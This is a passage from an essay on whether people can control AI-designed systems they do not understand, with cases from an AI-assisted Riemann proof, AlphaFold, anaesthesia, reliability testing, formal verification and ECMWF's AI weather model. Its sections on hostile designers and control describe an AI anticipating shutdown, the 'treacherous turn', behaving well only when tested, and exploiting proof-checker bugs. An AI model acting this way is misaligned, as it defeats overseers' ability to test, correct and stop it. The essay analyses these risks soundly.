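Alpöge's proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, about the number of solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even if a zero where it vanishes M times is counted M times. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times, say M, at each of the N solutions, so M × N is at most d and N is at most d/M. For a given d, a larger M gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions.

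It is hard to find a counterpart to M for ordinary whole numbers. In his note, Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial choice. They imitated repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to x, Claude proposed a chain of about √x lifts. The benefit grows in proportion to the chain's length, but some of the errors grow with its square, and the two balance at about √x.

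Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages:

1. Arithmetic, including the chain of theta lifts, shows that a certain weighted sum over primes never rises much above √x in selected ranges of x.
2. Analysis shows that a zero with a real part above ½ would push the sum above this limit, so there is no such zero.
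3. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each nontrivial zero on one side of ½ with one on the other. Since there are none above ½, there are none below it either.

The last two stages use well-understood techniques, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, reacting to an AI-written breakdown of the proof, wrote that it contains basically all the number theory of the last fifty years. The proof is therefore difficult even for specialists, few of whom have mastered every branch it draws on.

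### Attempts to understand the proof

Rubinstein published a guide on 21 November, the day after the release, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. It was 164 pages long, and a second version the next day had 265. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Within two days of the release, a specialist working with AI could therefore explain how the proof ends, but could not yet explain the thirteen hypotheses that make up the difficult part.

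Much of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. On 22 November, a volunteer proposed a version with 68% fewer files. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) reports that this involved removing 28,169 "thin wrappers" and merging many of the remaining files. Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, went much further and released a rewritten proof on 25 November. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code and proves the same five theorems as the original, and six kernels accepted it. An edition for human readers has about 300,000 lines.

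At 300 lines an hour, a person could read the compact edition in about six weeks, compared with thirty years for the original. Reading it would not be the same as understanding it, but the original's size was a poor guide to how difficult its ideas were and whether a person could learn them.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists other work from the first ten days. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of Sernau's version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that identifies the steps taken on trust. Fukui reports that the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration to produce a human-readable proof.

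A much fuller account appeared at the end of November. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on results in the existing mathematical literature, with no reference to the Lean code. It is more than 550 pages long and covers the arithmetic as well as the analysis. A sufficiently trained person can follow the whole argument, but readers have to check the prose themselves because the kernel checked only the Lean version. Any mistake they found would be a flaw in the written account and would not cast doubt on the theorem.

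*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, aims for brevity instead. It deals with inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. If we allow numbers such as 2 + i, where i is the square root of −1, then 5 is no longer prime because it equals (2 + i) × (2 − i), but 7 stays prime, so it is inert. Holtz derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on an average of a weighted sum over such primes. The sum only needs to be sampled at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, because these samples retain every effect that a zero with a real part above ½ would have. The paper explicitly does not derive the arithmetic bound that this argument needs. It therefore shortens only the part that was already easiest to explain, and the hardest part is still long.

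Mathematicians are also explaining the proof to each other in person. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Mathematicians can now explain what the theorem means, how it follows from the main inequality and which areas of number theory the rest of the proof uses. With Liu's account, they can also study the reasons for each step. It is harder to explain why the inequality should be true in a way that a number theorist could remember and use on another problem. In the week after the release, Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A 550-page derivation improves on that, but a reader can follow every line and still not see which ideas make the argument work.

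Successfully changing the proof would be better evidence of understanding. The company Axiom has already extended the method to similar functions for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. People normally need to understand a proof well to extend it like this. But McBurnett notes that AI did much of the work in every effort he lists, including this one, so the extension does not show that any person understands the method.

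### Whether it counts as a proof

Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what Alpöge's release amounted to before these explanations appeared. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight. They value proofs for giving people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians often trust colleagues about areas outside their expertise, but in principle they can always check for themselves. De Toffoli and Duede accept that published proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

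Fukui separates correctness from understanding. In his view, the kernel's check has settled whether the theorem is true, but an "understanding debt" remains because mathematicians cannot apply a method to new problems until somebody understands it. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) likewise holds that we now know the hypothesis is true even if we do not know how or why.

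De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is the weaker part of their case, because anyone with enough computing power can run the checks, and this requires less trust than mathematicians often place in one another. For example, the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and according to Fukui, no referee ever read all of it.

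A proof that people can read may also be wrong. In November, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page manuscript claiming to prove the generalized hypothesis. It was written without AI and was much easier to read than Alpöge's code. About ninety people used coding agents to translate it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the manuscript does not prove the hypothesis.

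The point about insight is stronger. Correctness alone has value, because thousands of published results assumed the hypothesis and now hold without that assumption. But mathematicians also expected a proof to teach them something new about primes, and they learned very little from 17 million uncommented lines. Both sides can accept this, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call something a "proof" if it establishes a theorem without explaining it.

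Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. They reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations, too long to check by hand, and had a computer check it. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the proof. People believed it because they had evidence that the computer was reliable, so in Tymoczko's view, accepting the theorem brought an element of experiment into mathematics.

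Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who admired a genius called Simon so much that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers. Mathematicians would have treated Claude much like Simon if they had accepted the Riemann hypothesis on its word. Instead, they ran the kernels, which are small enough for people to inspect. Georges Gonthier had likewise completed a proof of the four-colour theorem by 2005 that a general-purpose kernel could check. Tymoczko was right that an experimental element remains, because people still have to trust that their computers ran the kernels correctly, but this risk is small when different programs on different machines agree.

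His point about surveying applies more strongly to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Appel and Haken knew why checking their list would prove the theorem, and they needed the computer only to do the checking. Alpöge, by contrast, released his proof before he had mastered large parts of its strategy. But Gonthier's proof still needed a computer to go through the cases almost thirty years after the original, whereas Liu had a written version of the Riemann proof within two weeks. A proof that nobody can survey when it appears may therefore become possible to survey soon afterward.

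On 20 November, the proof satisfied the first premise of the argument about control more clearly than almost any other product of AI, since even the person who released it could not explain it from beginning to end. But it does not support the premise that control requires understanding. A true theorem does not break down or need adjusting when conditions change, so people who rely on it never have to take back control of it. If nobody had ever explained the proof, mathematicians would have understood less, but the thousands of results that assumed the hypothesis would have been just as secure.

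### Protein structures

The kernel of a proof assistant cannot check claims about nature, so biologists who use AI to predict protein shapes can test the results only by experiment. They also lack an explanation for the results.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It learned from the large public archive of structures that laboratories had already found. It also compares related proteins from different species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

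In 2020, AlphaFold 2 took part in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published, so no entrant could have seen the answers. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results.

AlphaFold 2 outputs a position for each atom in a protein and a confidence score for each part of the chain. The output does not show how the protein reaches its shape, such as which parts form first or how long folding takes. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether the steps by which prediction programs arrive at a structure might contain this information. They compared the steps of eight programs, including AlphaFold 2, with laboratory data on folding. The steps contained some information about how proteins fold, but they predicted it less well than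 a simple rule based on features such as the length of the chain.

The lack of a theory matters more here than it did for the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel's check covers all the infinitely many zeros, whereas a good contest score is evidence mainly about proteins similar to those in the contest. A theory of folding could help biologists predict where the model is likely to fail. For example, changing a single amino acid can make a protein too unstable to fold properly, yet AlphaFold 2 may still predict almost the same shape as for the original protein. A biologist who knows only the model's record would have little reason to expect this error.

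Biologists can still find such errors, because they can make the protein and examine it. They can also determine its structure without the model, though much more slowly. Laboratories have to keep training people in the experimental methods to preserve that option, even when a prediction is usually good enough.

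## Which kinds of control require understanding

The third premise of the argument is that people would have to understand AI-designed systems to take back control of them. That depends on the kind of control. Anyone who can find the switch can turn off a machine, but repairing it usually takes some knowledge of how it works.

### Five kinds of control

| Kind of control | What people do | What they need to understand |
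|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Switch the system off | How to operate it, and what else relies on it |
| Limiting | Restrict what it can take in, put out or use | Which outputs would do harm |
| Redirecting | Give it a different aim | How to operate it, if they can change its instructions or repeat the search; otherwise how to modify it safely |
| Repairing | Find a fault and correct it | How to diagnose faults and modify the system safely |
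| Replacing | Put another system in its place | What the old system was for, and how to design or obtain another |

The runaway book price on Amazon illustrates several of these. Either seller could have stopped the rise by withdrawing the book, or limited it by setting a maximum price of $200, without knowing anything about the other's pricing rule. It was harder to correct the rules so that the prices no longer drove each other up, because somebody first had to work out, as Michael Eisen did, that the percentages the sellers applied to each other's prices multiplied to more than 100%.

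To stop a system safely, people have to know what depends on it. A hospital that switches off its scheduling software needs to know which wards and laboratories take instructions from it. Staff can know this without reading the software's code. But if nobody has read the code of the programs connected to it either, there may be nobody who knows what those programs will do when the instructions stop.

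Limits work when the harm can be detected from outside the system. A fuse cuts the power to any circuit that draws too much current, including an evolved one that nobody can explain. It does not protect against a circuit that produces wrong outputs while drawing a normal current.

Engineers can redirect a design if they can change the score and run the search again, which is how they would get a pixelated filter for a different frequency. They may be unable to do this with a system that has adapted to its users over several years. They would then have to modify the existing system and predict the side effects.

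Repair is the kind of control that comes closest to requiring understanding. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, most of the beginners who had used AI freely could not fix the planted bug without AI. But they only needed to diagnose and correct one fault, not explain why the whole program was written as it was. People can sometimes avoid even the diagnosis by going back to a version from before the fault appeared.

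### Whether people can control what they cannot explain

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Yampolskiy, 2023), an essay by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the philosopher Tam Hunt, makes a much stronger claim about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Yampolskiy and Hunt argue that to control such an AI, people would have to be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. In their view, people cannot explain why current models produce a particular output, and could not predict a superintelligent AI's specific actions even if they knew its goals, because that would take equal intelligence. Without explanations or predictions, they would have nothing to verify. Yampolskiy and Hunt add that being only probably right is unacceptable when so much is at stake.

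The step about prediction is too quick, because someone who plays against a strong chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. They can also be sure that it will never move a bishop along a row, because the software that runs the board rejects illegal moves. Limits of this kind work without any insight into the program's choices. No engineer meets the demand for certainty, and Yampolskiy and Hunt themselves say that people can have only probabilistic confidence in ordinary software and in mathematicians' proofs.

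Yampolskiy and Hunt also argue that people could not simply switch off a superintelligent AI, because it would exist in many copies on different computers and would anticipate the attempt. If they are right, even stopping it would require people to predict its countermoves. A wireless filter makes no countermoves, and neither does most software, but a company may still struggle to stop every copy of an AI-written program that it has installed in a million devices.

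In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy analyst Dean Ball agrees that people may never fully explain neural networks. He classes them as emergent orders, which arise from human action but not from human design. His first example is markets, and he sees the same kind of order in evolution and brains. All of them come from long searches for what works, and attempts to explain them rationally tend to fail. Ball still expects engineers to make neural networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable". He thinks laws that demand perfect explanations will age badly.

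Ball's examples suggest that a rough understanding of a system allows modest control over it. A central bank can raise interest rates to slow an economy without knowing which firms will cut back, because it knows roughly which way the economy will respond. But the 2008 financial crisis surprised most regulators, who then had to repair a system whose connections they had not mapped. The crisis weakens the argument that markets prove people can govern what they don't understand.

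### General anaesthesia

General anaesthesia is a better example. Surgeons have used it since 1846, but biologists still don't agree on how the drugs make a person unconscious. They know that propofol, for instance, mainly strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells, but they don't know how quieter cells lead to loss of consciousness.

Anaesthetists control the drugs by measuring their effects. In the 1960s, researchers defined a standard dose for anaesthetic gases as the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients don't move when the surgeon makes the first cut. For sevoflurane, this is about 2% in a middle-aged adult. At about 1.3 times the standard dose, 95% of patients stay still. The anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and raises or lowers the dose in response. When the operation ends, the anaesthetist shuts off the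 gas, and the patient breathes it out and wakes up.

This way of working has become very safe. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952 and found that anaesthesia contributed to about one death per 1,560 operations. American death records from around 2000 suggest about eight deaths per million surgical hospital stays. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the improvement, which came mostly from better monitoring, drugs and training. None of it depended on a theory of consciousness.

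Anaesthetists do need more understanding when something goes wrong. In a few patients, some of the gases set off malignant hyperthermia, a runaway reaction in the muscles that used to kill most people who had it. In 1975, experiments on pigs showed that dantrolene, a muscle relaxant, could stop the reaction, and fewer than one in ten people who have it now die. To look for such a treatment, doctors had to know that the problem was in the muscles, but not how anaesthesia works or which gene made these patients vulnerable.

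The example shows that people can control some things they cannot explain. It is a weaker guide to AI-designed systems, because anaesthetists have several advantages. They treat one patient at a time, so a mistake does not harm everyone at once. Shutting off the gas usually returns the patient to normal. Human bodies have changed very little since 1846, so experience with one patient remains useful for the next. An operator who installs an AI-written update across an entire power grid has none of these advantages.

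### What testing can establish

Anaesthetists rely on a long record of use. For a new system, people have to build a record by testing, and they can use statistics to work out how much confidence a run of successful tests justifies.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, such a clean run is unlikely. To find the 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

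(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 0.3%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The tester can calculate this bound without knowing how the system works.

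The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would require running the system for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, more than a million years, to see a single failure. Even running 10,000 copies at once, the tester would wait an average of 114 years.

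Engineers can instead try to predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as they fix its bugs, but this can take too long when the program must be extremely reliable. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a flight system after 23 fixes, but the remaining bugs would by then show up so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

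Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, they will rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli object that at such low failure rates, testing whether the failures are unrelated would again take far too long. The same objection applies if several AI models write the versions, and models trained on much of the same code may well make the same mistakes.

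Testing works much better for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 16 months. Most systems also have much lower reliability targets than an aircraft. To show that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure, which a computer may finish in an afternoon. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that people can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although this is unlikely to be practical in all such cases.

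Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that a system that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of surviving another t hours, if that record is the only evidence. A thousand hours without failure therefore give little reason to expect a million more.

These limits apply whether or not anyone understands the system. Engineers accept an airliner's software without three billion hours of testing, partly because people have reviewed the design and can explain why it should work. If nobody understands a design, that evidence is missing, and testing cannot replace it at the highest levels of reliability.

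The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. If a company changes its software every day, yesterday's failure-free trials were, strictly speaking, trials of a different program.

### What formal verification adds

Formal verification can cover every case, including those nobody would think to test. It requires a specification of what the program must do, a mathematical model of the computer that runs it, a proof that the program always meets the specification in that model, and a checker that confirms each step of the proof.

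A computer can prove that Hillis's evolved sorters work, even though the reasons for their form remain unknown. The ones in his 1990 paper were sorting networks for 16 numbers. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. By a known theorem, a network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will correctly sort every list of numbers. (If it got some list wrong, a larger number would come before a smaller one in the output. Replacing every number at least as large as the larger one with 1, and the rest with 0, would give a list of 0s and 1s that the network also got wrong.) There are only 2^16, or 65,536, lists of sixteen 0s and 1s, so a computer can try them all almost instantly and prove that the network always works.

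Ordinary programs rarely have such a convenient theorem, so verifying them used to take years of expert work. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

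AI has made proofs much easier to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model must try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new interest in verification partly to the gap in understanding that AI coding agents leave.

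Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest effort so far. In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to find crashes. Anthropic turned each test into a general statement that the compiled program would exit normally on every input below a certain size. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement for the proof assistant Rocq to check.

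EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover all inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. The work took a few weeks.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs come to about 180 million lines. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need some 300 years of full-time work to read them all, but nobody has to because Rocq has checked them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

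The comparison with seL4 overstates what the newer work achieved, because the seL4 team proved something much stronger. Their proof shows that the kernel behaves as specified. Most of the library proofs show only that a program won't crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks. A decompression program that returned an empty file every time would pass. OpenNET reports one stronger result, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows the published standard for its data format.

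### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of programs' behavior. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it. The theorem is sometimes taken to mean that verification is hopeless.

This is because such a checker could tell whether any given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs the number 7. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 exactly when P finishes, so by checking it, the checker would also determine whether P finishes.

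In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that no program could reliably decide whether a superintelligent AI would harm people. But Rice's theorem applies to a checker that has to give the right answer for every program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, as the seL4 team did, or build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A buyer can also require an AI to write a proof along with each program, and refuse any program that comes without one. Every program accepted this way would be safe as long as the specification is right, though some safe programs would be rejected.

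The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a checker could go through them all. This is practical for Hillis's networks but not for a phone.

### Writing the specification

With formal verification, people need to understand the specification rather than the program. If the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, which is easy to forget because no human programmer would need to be told.

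Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that proofs have become easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now specifying and modelling the system. Their example is Boris Cherny, who had a Claude model translate some of Anthropic's software into Lean and got 16 proposed bug fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct.

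Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same difficulty in the company's own work. The company needed definitions and theorem statements in Lean that people could compare with a paper's informal claims. These were harder to write than the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until a human auditor could follow every line.

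Many rules are so obvious that nobody writes them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses bugs that break these rules. Such bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. For example, if an online shop accepts the same discount code twice, its software does not crash or misuse memory. A proof will rule out this mistake only if somebody has thought to state the rule against it.

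The Riemann hypothesis has a short, settled statement, but nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a program that gives good medical advice. Engineers can still prove that such a program follows particular rules, such as never recommending more than the maximum dose of a drug, even if they don't otherwise understand the system.

### What a proof leaves out

A guarantee covers only the verified parts of a system. The blog kirancodes.me examines lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. The bugs it describes were in the code that reads archive files, which the agents had not verified, and in the underlying software that runs Lean programs.

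One such gap affected libcrux, a verified cryptographic library that relied on a lower layer of code giving programs direct access to a processor's instructions. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the library's makers, says a bug in that layer made the library produce wrong results. It considers it accurate but misleading to call this a bug in the lower layer, because users experienced it as a failure of the library. Bhargavan (2026), writing on behalf of Cryspen, which makes libcrux, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should state exactly what they verified, against which specification and on what assumptions. He says the company has begun revising its documentation accordingly.

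The label "formally verified" can therefore mean very different things. Keles (2026) makes the same complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. In October 2025, Succinct announced the verification of all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. Cody Gunton later explained that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts, but had known limitations and other gaps that nobody had noticed at the time.

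A proof can also stop applying when conditions change. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about forty seconds into its flight in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from the Ariane 4, failed when a number related to the rocket's sideways speed became too large for the memory set aside for it. The engineers had deliberately left out a check on this number because it could never get that large on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 flew a different path. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

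Here the design rationale would have helped, because anyone who knew why the check was missing and how the new rocket would fly could have seen that the reason no longer applied. A design produced by search may depend on its conditions in the same way without anyone having said so. Adrian Thompson had to heat and cool his tone detector to learn that it needed a certain temperature. A proof helps somewhat, because whoever writes it has to state its assumptions, but people still have to notice when one becomes false.

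### When the designer may be hostile

So far, the faults have been accidents. Evidence from testing becomes much weaker if the designer may have wanted to deceive the testers.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic demonstration in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a compiler that secretly added a way to break in whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, and that added this same behaviour to any new copy of the compiler. He could then delete every trace of it from the source code and the behaviour would persist, so someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

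Testing would be unlikely to reveal such a trick either. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 128-bit number. Trying every possible number at a rate of a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. After three million clean trials with random numbers, a tester could correctly say that random inputs cause failures less than once in a million uses, but an attacker who knows the number will enter it deliberately.

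A designer can also make a system behave well whenever it detects a test. Volkswagen did this with about 11 million diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. Yampolskiy and Hunt fear that an AI might do something similar on its own, and cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until people can no longer stop it.

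A search can produce the same effect without hostile intent, because it selects whatever scores well. For example, some of Krenn's detector designs were sensitive only at the frequencies tested. Testers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the search. A designer that can guess the hidden tests is harder to guard against.

Formal verification protects better against a hostile designer, because a proof must cover every input, including the secret number. If the specification forbids the misbehaviour, there is no valid proof for a program that misbehaves. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for the 123 libraries, also remove the need to trust the compiler. But a program that has been proved never to crash could still secretly send a user's passwords to somebody else. A hostile designer would put the harm in behaviour the specification doesn't cover, so people should check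 any specification the designer writes.

They also have to protect the checker. Developers have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq (formerly Coq). An honest author is unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, but an AI that searches for any proof the checker will accept might exploit one, whether or not it means harm. Running several independent checkers, as volunteers did for the Riemann proof, makes such an exploit much less likely to succeed. Axiom, a cryptography company, designed its proof checks with "potentially adversarial AI behavior" in mind when it verified circuits for two standard hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data. It still had people review the specifications.

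People can defend even against Ken Thompson's trick without reading machine code. David A. Wheeler showed that they can compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, this should produce an exact copy of it, and any difference calls for an investigation. The method works as long as the second compiler does not contain the same trick, so it depends on having a tool that the hostile designer did not help make.

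## Replacing a system instead of understanding it

People who have another system that does the same job can switch off one designed by AI without ever understanding it. This is a serious objection to the argument's third premise, that taking back control requires understanding. It also weakens the second premise, because people who can easily change to another system don't really depend on the first one.

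### Three routes

The safest option is to keep an older or simpler system running as a fallback, one that people understand and can switch to. Ships, for example, still carry a magnetic compass as well as satellite navigation. If staff use the fallback every day, they know it works and stay in practice, but somebody has to pay for two systems.

Returning to an older design takes fewer resources than keeping a backup running, but the older design may fail if its surroundings have changed. In the days before 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that handled its customers' orders. On 1 August, orders began to arrive with a flag that switched on a disused trading program in the old software, so the eighth server flooded the market with unwanted orders. Engineers responded by removing the new software from the other seven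 servers, which then also ran the disused program. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

People can also build a simpler system to the same specification. Hillis's best evolved network for sorting 16 numbers used 61 comparisons. An engineer who wanted a network they could explain could use Ken Batcher's 1968 design, which sorts each half of the list separately and then merges the halves. It needs 63 comparisons, about 3% more. This replacement is easy because sorting has an exact specification and the simpler design already exists. In other cases, the simpler system can perform much worse. The version of Krenn's neutron-star detector that physicists could explain had only half the sensitivity. If nobody has built the simpler system in advance, people who stop using the original also have to do without a system until the replacement is ready.

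### Two weather models at ECMWF

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation supported by 35 countries, has taken the first route. Its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move, step by step. Meteorologists can say what each part of the code represents.

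The newer model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), contains no such equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and outputs the state six hours from now. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as input and repeats the step. Engineers trained it on weather records since 1979, and nobody can find a law of motion by reading its parameters.

ECMWF put the first version into operation alongside the IFS on 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). On 1 July, it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). Second versions of both followed on 12 May 2026, and on 4 December ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) described experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

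Three sources compare the accuracy of the two models. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) summarises ECMWF's own scores, and Haiden (2026) counts unusually large errors. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compares wind forecasts with measurements at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025.

| What the model forecasts | AIFS compared with IFS | Source |
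|---|---|---|
| Most variables, several days ahead | Errors typically 5–15% smaller | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Rain and snow | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of extra warning | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Winter temperature outside the tropics, five days ahead | Typically 10–20% fewer large errors, occasionally 50% | Haiden |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially smaller errors | Haiden and Chevallier |
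| Strength of tropical cyclones | Generally larger errors, because it makes storms too weak | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Wind speed at weather stations | Substantially worse before statistical correction, much closer after it | Kocsis and Baran |

The result for wind is surprising, because ECMWF's technical advisory committee had noted that the AIFS was the better model for wind, especially over Europe and over flat land. The AIFS divides the world into squares about 30 kilometres across and the IFS into squares of about 9, so the AIFS may miss ridges and valleys that affect the wind at a particular station. That would fit Kocsis and Baran's finding that correcting for systematic errors removed much of the gap.

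A fallback would be especially valuable if the learned model failed in the most dangerous weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether this happens, including a study in which physics-based models were better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. However, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI ensembles clearly beat the IFS ensemble on record heat, in every region and at every forecast range considered. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, who wrote it, attribute many of the earlier results to comparisons between single forecasts produced with different objectives. For example, a model trained to keep its average error small tends to avoid extreme predictions. Their study covers only heat, so it doesn't settle the question for cold or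 wind.

In an update for its users, ECMWF (2026) compared the AIFS's gains to about ten years of research and development. Relying on the IFS alone would therefore set ECMWF back about a decade on these measures, and each forecast would take about ten times as long to produce. But the IFS was the standard that other weather models had to beat until very recently, and airlines and flood services managed with it. They would also keep some things that the AIFS cannot yet provide. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for fine detail and for forecasts that link the atmosphere with the oceans and other parts of the Earth system.

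ECMWF uses the AIFS every day and would be worse off without it, but could manage. So the second premise is true of this system only in a weak sense.

### What it costs to keep both

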